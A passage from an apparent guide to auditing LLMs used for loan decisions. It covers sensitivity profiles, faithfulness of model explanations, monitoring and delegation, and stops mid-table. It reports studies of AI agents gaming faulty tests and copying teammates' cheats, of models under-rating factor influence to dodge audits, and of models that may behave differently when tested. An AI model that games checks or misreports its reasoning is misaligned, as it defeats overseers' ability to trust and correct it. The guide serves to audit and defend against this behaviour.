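The lender should also compare the results file by file, because opposite shifts cancel in an average. The test files should include some matched pairs, such as the same application with the options in both orders. An update could make the model more sensitive to option order without changing the overall approval rate. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the lender then has to rerun the profile.

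Sentinels work less well against a provider that wants to hide a change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test queries, or that mix answers from the advertised model with answers from a cheaper one. Sentinels that look like ordinary applications and arrive among live ones are hard to recognise. Mixing is harder to catch, because a small share of substituted answers barely moves the average. *API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model, because honest changes to settings mainly shift the whole batch of answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model running on the tester's own computer, but a tester can't run that copy if the weights are closed.

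A small lender does not have to do all this monitoring alone. *You've Changed* (2025) detects model changes from statistics of the generated text and suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories. These could warn of general changes, but the lender would still need its own sentinels to see how those changes affect its loans.

### Asking the model what moved it

Asking the model which factor mattered most takes much less work. One extra sentence in the prompt produces a reason for every decision, without thousands of test runs.

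*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether such answers match what models do. A model chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the most important attribute. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The study covered four models, each with and without reasoning, and choices between drugs, policies and software. For each combination of model, reasoning setting and theme, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute, then checked the estimates on 100 new problems.

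The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' new choices, so the models weighed the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the most influential one, according to those weights, only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were close calls. In a version of the comparison based on the option the model chose, the named attribute differed from the most influential one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

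Even the 61% may be inflated by chance, because an option has only one, two or three advantages in these problems and naming one at random would often be correct. If the three ratings were equally common, random naming would match roughly 60% of the time or more in the cases where the weights predicted the right choice. The models matched in at most 76% of those cases (61.0 / 80.4).

Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one they identified from their weights. Removing the identified attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. In the main test, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when only the order of presentation or the random draw differed. Removing the named attribute may therefore have changed the choice only slightly more often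 than reordering the prompt or drawing again would have.

These were artificial choices between two options, and the models included small ones such as GPT-5-nano. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model answered 200 problems from each of four benchmarks and rated the influence of each part of the problem from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each part three times and recorded how often the answer changed. This took about 14,000 queries per model, slightly more than the lender's 12,000.

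They scored the ratings as 1 minus the average squared gap between the rating and the measured rate of change.

| Benchmark | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.965 |
| Questions drawing on several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.783 |
| Questions about social bias (BBQ) | 0.709 |
| Questions needing unstated reasoning steps (StrategyQA) | 0.458 |

A model that rated every part 0.5 would score at least 0.75, because its ratings could never be more than 0.5 away from the measured rates. On the last two benchmarks, the models' average scores were below 0.75. The measured rates are rough, since they come from only three replacements per part, but this doesn't change the minimum score for rating every part 0.5.

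#### Why the choice of checks matters

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when someone rewards a model for accurate ratings but can check only some of them. Concentrating the checks on the factors that the model rates as important can reward it for rating them too low. Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, and that each check uses three trials. A model that truthfully reports 0.5 still loses some of its score whenever somebody checks, because three trials can't give a rate of exactly 0.5. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. If the model reports 0 instead, it avoids the check and loses nothing.

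A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule reported zero influence for 36.9% of the factors. When the checks didn't depend on the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. Assigning 10% of the checks regardless of the ratings restored truthful reports in about 98% of cases. The real models nearly always chose the highest-scoring report when the prompt listed the scores, but they adapted much less when it only described the rule. The study is therefore better evidence about audit design than about deliberate concealment by current models.

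A lender should therefore not drop a factor from its list just because the model's output describes it as unimportant, and should randomly pick some of the factors it tests.

### What access to the weights adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, an auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what other behaviour emerges. The paper also argues that auditors should see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

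Later research has answered part of this argument. In *AuditBench*, tools without internal access did better overall than tools with it, and testers can now use border inputs to detect small changes from text alone. However, the internal method of Cyberey, Ji and Evans indicated a dependence on gender that group averages missed. Matched pairs would catch some of it, but only for text edits the tester thinks of.

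The argument against black-box testing is weaker for a sensitivity profile than for a general safety audit, because an evaluator can measure a factor's effect directly by querying the model. Access to the weights would help more with stress tests, where the hard part is finding the rare input that causes a failure, and with explaining an effect that a profile reveals.

#### Tracing an effect through the model

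Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used the weights to study why prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs. As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Call the hidden states of two prompts h₀ and h₁. For a small difference between them, the change in the log-probability of an answer is approximately limited by

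|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the double bars denote length. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu had expected a good model to bring such prompts closer together as it processed them. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording, which is evidence that the distance contributes to that sensitivity.

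The formula gives only an upper limit, so the output may change little even when the value is large. It is also an approximation for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

*Beyond Importance* measures the influence of individual components inside a model. It replaces a component's output for one prompt with its output for another and records the change in the answer's score. It divides the average squared change by twice the variance, as in Jansen's formula for the total-order index. It also repeats the test with the component's output set to zero. If swapping in the other prompt's output lowers the score more than zeroing does, the component was probably carrying specific information.

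On questions of fact, replacing the output of one first-layer component in GPT-2 small gave an index 2.3 times as high as setting that output to zero. The component ranked first out of 24 in the replacement test, but between 9th and 13th in three standard methods. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing the component's output with its output for a sentence about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from 1st place to 95th. A lender with the weights could similarly look for the components through which an applicant's name affects a decision. But the study covered only two small models and single-word predictions, so it doesn't show that the method would work for loans.

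#### Instability behind an unchanged answer

A model can give the same answer to two wordings while relying on different combinations of words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied this in 50 open models. They masked different subsets of the words in a multiple-choice question and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, v. For two words, the interaction is

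v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is the same calculation as for four versions of a loan file. The researchers extended it to larger groups of words, then made a trivial change to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and repeated the calculation. In one example, this lowered the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06.

When a prompt change altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 3 to 7% kept their sign and approximate size. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models were less sensitive when they were larger, had additional training on example answers, or were given worked examples in the prompt.

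This result suggests that a model can be unstable even when its flip rate is zero, but how unstable is uncertain. Calculating an interaction between four words involves adding and subtracting 16 outputs, so independent fluctuations in those outputs would be four times as large in the result. This arithmetic may account for some of the instability, especially in large groups of words, where the researchers found the most. The test sentences also had words missing, which makes them unlike anything in a loan file.

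The calculation doesn't strictly require the weights either. A customer who gets token probabilities could approximate it by replacing words with a placeholder. The question about eggs has 13 words to mask, including the options, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 versions of it for just one prompt. It would be more useful for most lenders to use those queries to test realistic combinations of factors.

### What to ask a vendor for

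Because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, a US bank has to obtain most of what it needs from a model vendor by contract. Before it relies on a profile, it could ask for:

- a pinned version, with a stated retirement date and at least 90 days in which both the old and the new version are available
- advance notice of changes to the model, hidden instructions, safety filters and default settings
- an identifier in every response that shows which model and configuration produced it
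- token probabilities for the answer, where the model can supply them
- written permission to test automatically and to share the results with supervisors
- access for an independent auditor to examine the model's internals on the vendor's premises, if the decisions carry high stakes

The notice period matters most, because a lender can do little about an alarm from its sentinels if the tested version is already gone. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead run an open-weight model on computers it controls, which would prevent silent updates and allow tests of the model's internals. It would then have to maintain the system itself and might have to accept a less capable model.

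## Whether a profile holds in situations it did not cover

A sensitivity profile summarises runs the lender has already done, but the lender wants to know how the model will treat future applications. Those applications can differ from the tested ones in four ways.

| What is new | Example | What the old profile supports |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a known factor | An income that nobody tested | An estimate inside the tested range, a guess beyond it |
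| A combination of known factors | A self-employed applicant with a landlord's reference | An estimate, if the lender measured the interactions |
| A factor nobody listed | A broker attaches a personal letter | Nothing about its effect |
| The setup | The model can now read earlier decisions | A list of factors to retest, but not the size of their effects |

### New values and a new mix of cases

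Average effects and sensitivity indices depend on the mix of cases, as in the loan example, but the lender can sometimes correct for a new mix without new runs. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) recompute total-order indices for a different mix by reweighting the existing runs.

The same method works for average effects. Suppose 100 of the lender's 500 test files are borderline. Listing "decline" first lowers the approval rate by 12 points among these files and by 1 point among the rest, so the overall drop is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. If a recession doubles the share of borderline applicants to 40%, the drop grows to 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4 points.

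Reweighting reduces precision. If each file has a weight w, the whole set gives estimates about as precise as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted files would. In this example the borderline files have a weight of 2 and the others 0.75, so the 500 files are equivalent to 400. If only five of the files came from seasonal workers, who then grew to 20% of applicants, each of the five would get a weight of 20, and the 500 files would be equivalent to only about 108.

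Hart and Gremaud also search for the change in the mix of inputs that would alter an index most. They divide the possible inputs into boxes, work out whether giving each box more weight would raise or lower the index, and then shift all the weights in the most damaging direction. A lender could do this with groups of applicants to see how bad a row of its profile might become if the mix of applicants changed.

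Weighting the results cannot make up for cases the lender never ran. In the first invented profile, approval fell by 29 points when monthly income dropped from $2,400 to $1,800. A straight line would put the fall at $2,100 at 14.5 points. But if the model treats $2,000 as a cut-off, approval does not fall at all at $2,100 and falls by the full 29 points at $1,900. Outside the tested range, the lender has a result on only one side, so it cannot interpolate.

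Wording has no scale, so a sentence that closely resembles a tested one can mean something quite different. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios that changed their meaning. In a scenario about a person campaigning to release prisoners, they changed "wrongfully convicted" to "rightfully convicted". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's rating barely moved, from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the scenarios, the edits shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and four models' ratings by 0.42 to 1.25.

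The correlation between the models' ratings and people's fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the edited ones. Part of that drop comes from the choice of scenarios. People had rated every original as clearly good or clearly bad, so a model could score well just by sorting good acts from bad, but many of the edited scenarios were in between. The difference in the size of the shifts is better evidence that these models, which are now old, overlooked the edits.

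GPT-4o mini would have looked stable in a profile that covered only irrelevant factors. A lender should therefore also test small edits that should change the decision, such as replacing "proof of income attached" with "proof of income requested".

### New combinations

A lender that has measured single effects and pairwise interactions can add them up to predict the model's decisions for combinations of factors it never tested. These predictions are accurate only if interactions among three or more factors are small. The lender can check this by running a few dozen of the untested combinations. The predictions fail badly when a model follows a switch-like rule, as the shopping agents did when one sentence about the user's preferences made ratings and prices almost irrelevant.

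Details that look harmless can also bring out an effect that seemed absent. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job applicants to interview. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated applicants of different races and genders almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. The size of the gap varied unpredictably with the combination of details in the prompt.

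One possible reason is that irrelevant factors matter most in borderline cases. A name that hardly affects a strong candidate's chances can matter much more once a stricter instruction makes that candidate borderline. This could explain the effect of the 10% rule, though it is less obvious why a description of company culture would have a similar effect.

A change in a lender's credit policy can therefore invalidate the rows for irrelevant factors too. If the lender tightens its criteria, it should remeasure the effect of names and option order on the files that have become borderline.

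### Factors nobody listed

A profile does not measure the effect of anything that stayed the same in every test. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one added sentence can change a model's choices. The researchers asked open models to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." When each sentence appeared alone, the models' choices correlated with gender stereotypes about the role. The researchers then added a sentence before it that used "her" or "his" for the customer. That pronoun reveals nothing about the mechanic, yet it became the best predictor of the model's choice, and the correlation with stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

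In 19 to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, a simple habit such as repeating the earlier pronoun couldn't explain the effect. The task exaggerates the problem, because the models had to choose a pronoun without any real evidence, and a loan file contains much more. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure a row on short, isolated cases and then rely on it for ten-page files.

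A lender can look for missing factors just by querying the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search tested on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might matter. Further model calls write two versions of each case, one with more of the factor and one with less. The McNemar test then checks whether the decisions that differ between versions favor one version more often than chance would explain. The search drops factors early if they seem unlikely to matter and stops when the evidence is clear, which saves about a third of the queries.

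The search tested 152 candidate factors for loans. It found that English proficiency and formal writing influenced some models, though these factors seldom appeared in the models' reasoning. The search discards factors that do appear there, because the researchers were looking for hidden influences. A lender should keep those factors too, since an applicant loses the loan whether or not the influence is hidden.

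### A changed setup

Changing how a model is asked for a decision can affect the decision more than changing the case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers edited the stories and, separately, changed how they asked for the verdict.

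| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 8% |
| Small edits, such as a trivial detail | 8% |
| Point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 23% |
| Same instructions moved to the system message | 23% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55% |

Moving the instructions to the system message, the part of the prompt that normally holds the operator's standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. One model's profile is therefore a poor guide even to how much a new setup will change another model's verdicts.

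The last three rows overstate the contrast with the edits. They come from a sample balanced across the four verdicts, so in about half of its disputes GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the easiest to change. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and these rarely changed. In the bottom row, a second model also had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

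More encouragingly for a lender, switching from structured to unstructured questions had a similar effect however the researchers had edited the story, so there was little sign that setup and wording interacted. Only a direct comparison of the edits under each setup would establish that the profile's existing rows still hold under a new setup.

#### Other agents

An agent working with other agents sees things that a single-agent test includes only if the tester adds them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the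 faulty test, or they could cheat by making that test pass.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A profile measured on agents working alone would not have included this influence.

Part of the change came from a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid kept the sentence in place and planted accepted cheats in the record to measure their separate effect.

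| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat cheated themselves. Seeing an accepted cheat also influenced agents later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen one earlier cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

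Most of these experiments planted the record instead of waiting for a real teammate to write it, so a tester can measure this influence with one agent and a text file. If a lender's model can read earlier decisions, the lender should add "a colleague approved a file without proof of income" to its list of factors and start a new session for every applicant. But a planted record can't show how a habit builds up. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

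The experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and even there the spread depended on the task. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem. The 94% is therefore evidence that teammates can matter a great deal, but it would be a poor basis for predicting loan decisions.

### The case for and against transfer

Some effects keep their direction from one type of decision to another. Arcuschin and colleagues reported 22 hidden gender effects across hiring, loans and admissions, all favouring women, and 21 effects of race or ethnicity, all favouring minorities. Several of these findings come from slightly different tests of the same bias, so the gender effects cover 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and the race or ethnicity effects cover 10. The researchers reported no such effect in the remaining combinations. Knowing the direction helped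 to predict which group an effect would favour, but not whether there would be an effect.

Even the direction of an effect can reverse when the signal or the country changes. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left names out of résumés for jobs in Singapore and signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies and volunteering. Across 18 models, applicants with Chinese and Caucasian markers did best, and those with Malay and Indian markers did worst. The same group also did best in all four models tested with only the stated language changed. That test excluded differences in hobbies, which may be relevant to a job, as a robotics club is for an engineer.

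Tan and colleagues tested models in two formats. In one, the models chose between a résumé with markers and the same résumé without them. In the other, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100. The broad ethnic ordering was similar in both, but the gender effects differed. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but Malay and Indian women ranked above the men in the direct choices. A lender that tests with side-by-side comparisons could therefore get the direction of a gender effect wrong for a system that scores applicants one at a time.

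Arcuschin and colleagues also carried three factors from the task where they had found them to the other two.

| Factor | Found in | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish fluency | Hiring (+4.0 points) | Loans −0.5, admissions +4.8, neither significant |
| English proficiency | Loans | Hiring +21.5 points, but the models usually mentioned it |
| Writing formality | Loans | Hiring −1.3 points, not significant |

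They excluded English proficiency and writing formality from the admissions test because the models already cited them openly. The estimate for Spanish fluency in admissions was slightly larger than the original but too uncertain to be conclusive, so it does not clearly show a failure to transfer. The loan test for Spanish fluency also seems to have used a different model. English proficiency clearly mattered in both tasks where they tested it.

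A shared brand name is weak evidence that two models have the same profile, so a new version needs fresh measurements too. Tan and colleagues found that models within the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families differed widely, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra responded quite differently to one accepted cheat. For framing, it may still be safer to transfer a profile between models than between tasks. *DeFrame* (2026) found that positive and negative wordings affected demographic groups differently from task to task, but fairly consistently across models.

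The more ambitious hope is to measure a general tendency once and use it to predict behaviour on any task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent a tendency such as risk aversion as a number, θ. Each task has a band from l to u in which the tendency does no harm, and the chance of success is

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

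Here, a controls how sharply the chance of success falls at the edges of the band, and A scales that chance so that its maximum is 100%. For example, a model might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model picks the third and a very cautious one picks the first, so only a model in the middle reliably succeeds.

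Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, so these models differed more than ordinary models do. They also wrote easy questions whose answers could depend on little except the tendency. It is still unknown whether a single number for "caution" would predict decisions on real loan files.

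Other measures may stop predicting behaviour when the session changes. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions predicted some of their behaviour within the same session. When the description and the behaviour came from separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but hardly changed for two other traits.

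A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in live use. Even files with exactly the tested values may then get different decisions, whichever factors were tested. A profile's list of factors is therefore the part most likely to hold in a new situation, followed by the direction of an effect and then its size. An old profile can help a lender decide which factors to test first on a new loan product, but the lender still has to run the test.

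### Predicting a family of cases in advance

A lender can measure how well its own profile transfers by leaving out a whole group of cases, predicting the effects in that group and comparing the predictions with new runs. Leaving out random files is too easy a test, because each one will closely resemble some of the files that remain. The lender should choose groups it can recognise in live applications, such as pensioners or the self-employed.

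Suppose the lender measures how much approval falls when "decline" comes first, with the same number of files in each of six families. For each family, it predicts the effect from the average of the other five. With n families in the calculation, a standard deviation s between them and the usual t-value, the interval for a new family is

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The table shows 80% intervals for invented results.

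| Family left out | Predicted effect, in points | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | −8 (−15 to −1) | −5 |
| Pensioners | −8 (−15 to −2) | −4 |
| Students | −8 (−15 to −1) | −6 |
| Joint applications | −8 (−15 to 0) | −7 |
| Part-time | −7 (−15 to 0) | −8 |
| Self-employed | −6 (−9 to −3) | −15 |

Five of the six measured effects fall inside their intervals, about as many as 80% intervals should contain. But wide enough intervals would contain every effect, so the lender also needs to measure the size of the errors. The profile's predictions were off by 3.2 points on average, which is better than the 7.5 points from predicting no effect for any family.

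However, it failed where it mattered most, because the self-employed lost more than twice as many approvals as predicted. Nothing in the results for the other five families suggested they would. Using all six families, the 80% interval for a seventh is −14 to −1. This is much wider than the −9 to −4 in the first invented profile, because that interval was for the average over a fixed mix of applicants. A lender that uses the narrow interval for a new group of customers will be overconfident.

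The lender should write down the predictions, setup and scoring rule before it runs the left-out family. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of one test for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. A tester who was free to choose among them afterwards could probably find one that confirms a favourite prediction. Vaid fixed a prediction interval for each hypothesis before launch, based on the rates in earlier experiments.

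The same test works for a new setup. Before giving the model a new tool, the lender can predict each row of the profile with the tool switched on, then test the predictions on a few hundred files. If the predictions fail for the first three rows, the lender should remeasure the whole profile.

### Monitoring in use

#### Flagging unfamiliar cases

Software can compare each live application with the tested files before the model processes it. The simplest check is whether every field lies within its tested range and every category appeared in the test. This misses odd combinations, such as a 24-year-old pensioner, so the lender should also count how many tested files resemble the application on several fields at once. For free text, the lender can convert the application into an embedding and measure the distance to the nearest tested file. If the lender sets a distance limit that 2% of ordinary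 files exceed, and 6% of live files exceed it a few months later, the applicants have changed.

Disagreement between repeated answers is another useful flag. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that an edit was more likely to flip a model's verdict on a dispute if its repeated verdicts on that dispute varied. The estimated flip rate was roughly twice as high for disputes with high variation as for those with low variation. If the lender runs each file three times, an applicant with a 70% chance of approval will get mixed answers 63% of the time, compared with 6% for an applicant with a 98% chance. Repeated runs identify borderline cases, but a model can answer consistently on a case it has misinterpreted, so the lender still needs the range checks.

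#### Rerunning live cases

The live record contains only one version of each application, but the lender can create the missing version. Each month it can take a random sample of, say, 200 applications, change one factor in a copy of each and run the copy through the same setup. The copies must not trigger payments or letters, so an agent that uses tools needs simulated versions of them. Because the applications are current, the reruns include combinations and unlisted details that the original test lacked. The copies also look like real applications, so the test is harder for the model to detect.

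In the invented example, 45 of the profile's 500 pairs flipped when the option order changed, so the lender should expect between about 10 and 28 flips among 200 new pairs, with 95% probability. This range allows for both the uncertainty in the original estimate and chance variation in the new sample. The lender should also check the direction of the flips, since they could shift from balanced to one-sided without changing the total.

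With ten factors and twelve months, the lender makes 120 checks a year, and about six will fall outside their intervals by chance. If it acts only when a factor is outside its interval two months in a row, it can expect a false alarm about once every three years. This delays action by a month, which may be too long for a legally sensitive factor. For those factors, the lender could use a larger sample and a wider interval, and act the first time a factor falls outside it.

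The lender can add reruns for flagged cases but should report them separately. Flagged cases are unusual by design, so including them in the monthly rate would make the model look less stable than it is for most applicants. The lender should also decide beforehand what to do when a real applicant's decision flips after a change of name. The obvious answer is to send that file to a person, even though applicants outside the sample won't get the same review.

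#### Triggers for measuring again

The lender should agree on the triggers before launch, when nobody has a reason to explain an alarm away.

| Trigger | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The share of flagged cases doubles | Reweight the old runs, then test the new kinds of case |
| A factor's reruns fall outside the interval twice in a row | That row, on several hundred fresh files |
| The lender changes its credit policy | All rows, on files that have become borderline |
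| The model gains a tool, a longer history or access to other agents' work | The whole profile, before the change goes live |
| The provider changes the model, or a sentinel raises an alarm | The whole profile |
| Staff or brokers report a phrase that seems to work | A new row for that phrase |
| A year passes without any of these | The most important rows, and a fresh search for missing factors |

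## Deciding what to delegate on the strength of a profile

Once the lender has a profile, it must decide how large an effect it will accept and how much authority to give the model. The effects of relevant factors are fairly easy to judge because the panel has already set an expected range for each. Choosing a standard for irrelevant factors is harder.

### Standards for irrelevant factors

The lender could require that no irrelevant factor has a detectable effect. This rule is easy to explain to applicants, and nobody has to say how much unfairness is tolerable. But a lender that wants its model to pass will run a small test, which can miss larger effects. The invented name test could reliably detect an average effect of about 2.2 points with 500 pairs, but only about 7 points with 50 pairs. With 100,000 pairs, a model could fail over a shift of 0.2 points.

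Stating a bound, such as 2 points, and using an equivalence test removes this incentive, because a test that is too small fails. The bound is hard to choose. Five factors that each count 2 points against an applicant could together count 10. An average over all files can also hide a large effect on a few of them. If a factor affects only the 8% of applicants who are near the threshold, an average effect of 1 point means 12.5 points for those applicants. The panel should therefore set one bound for all files and another for borderline files.

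Another standard is that the model must be no worse than the people who now decide. This is the relevant comparison for an applicant who would otherwise face a loan officer. But if loan officers discriminate, that doesn't excuse a model that discriminates as much as they do.

The bound can also depend on the harm, an approach related to *HALF*'s "harm-aware" evaluation of fairness. If the lender puts the cost of an arbitrary refusal at $300 and will accept at most $30,000 of this harm a month, it can tolerate 100 arbitrary refusals, or 0.5% of 20,000 applications. The same budget would allow 15,000 misrouted emails at $2 each, which nobody would accept, so the lender also needs a ceiling on the rate. A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the harm. A hundred arbitrary refusals are more objectionable if they all fall on one ethnic group than if they are spread over all applicants.

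For a lender, a fixed bound seems best for protected attributes such as race, and a harm-based bound for everything else. The lender should report its staff's results next to both bounds, since a model that misses its bound may still be better than the people it would replace.

### How steady are people?

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same instructions for two tasks: rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had an original set of instructions and nine variations. Ten people answered each combination of text and instructions, and each model answered each one 100 times. The researchers measured how much each variation changed the spread of answers, on a score where zero means no change.

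| Task | Change to the instructions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Offensiveness | Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Offensiveness | Typing error in a label | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Emotion | Synonyms for the labels | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Emotion | "Be careful with your answer" | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

People averaged 0.32 and the models 0.22, but most of the human figure is probably noise, so the difference may not mean that people are less stable. With ten answers per text, chance alone produces a large score, and people scored 0.31 even when only a conjunction changed. Their scores also varied less from one change to another, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.14 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that both respond to new labels, but that typing errors and reversed labels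 affect people less than models.

However, eight of the 18 variations also changed people's answers significantly, when chance would produce about one. That count probably overstates the effect of the wording, because the test treats all answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts under one set of instructions. A few harsh raters in one group would look like an effect of the wording. The participants were also online workers making subjective judgments, so the figures can't be used as a benchmark for underwriters.

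Evidence from data analysis is mixed too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that researchers' beliefs about immigration shifted their results, while two AI agents told to hold such a belief showed no detectable shift. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), giving agents a belief made their analyses diverge. A lender therefore can't assume that its model will be steadier than its staff, or the reverse.

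An organization also can't rely on asking its staff what influences their decisions. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents saw listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the agents largely denied it.

The lender can measure its staff's sensitivity by randomly assigning the two versions of a file to different underwriters. Because no underwriter sees both versions, this measures the average effect but not the flip rate. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect in borderline files takes about 400 decisions on each version, and more if only a few underwriters take part. A field experiment at 108 large US firms, which found a racial gap of 1.6 points within employers, already provides a human benchmark for hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models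 against it.

### Levels of delegation

An organisation can give a model some authority without delegating everything to it. It can use levels like those in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an online study of AI advisers in which participants chose separately whether to consult an adviser, let it draft a message for review or let it act for them.

| Outcome | When the profile supports it | Example |
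|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Every row meets its standard | The model decides all loans up to $3,000 |
| Delegate within limits | The rows meet their standards for some kinds of case | The model decides only for salaried applicants |
| Route some cases to people | Unwanted effects occur mainly in cases that software can identify | Staff decide borderline files |
| Use as advice only | Unwanted effects occur across all kinds of case, but the output is still useful | Staff decide every file and consult the model |
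| Refuse | Income barely matters, or the model penalises a protected group and no repair works | The lender keeps its current process |

The first three outcomes also require adequate accuracy. The lender could also limit the model to approving loans, not refusing them. This protects applicants from arbitrary refusals that no person has reviewed, but a favoured group could still get more automatic approvals, so the lender would have to keep measuring that effect.

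### An example with 20,000 applications

Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a month, and 8% of them are near the threshold between approval and refusal. An irrelevant change in wording flips the model's decision on 25% of those applications and 0.5% of the rest. These figures are invented and leave out ordinary noise.

| Files | Number | Flip rate | Decisions that depend on the wording |
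|---|---|---|---|
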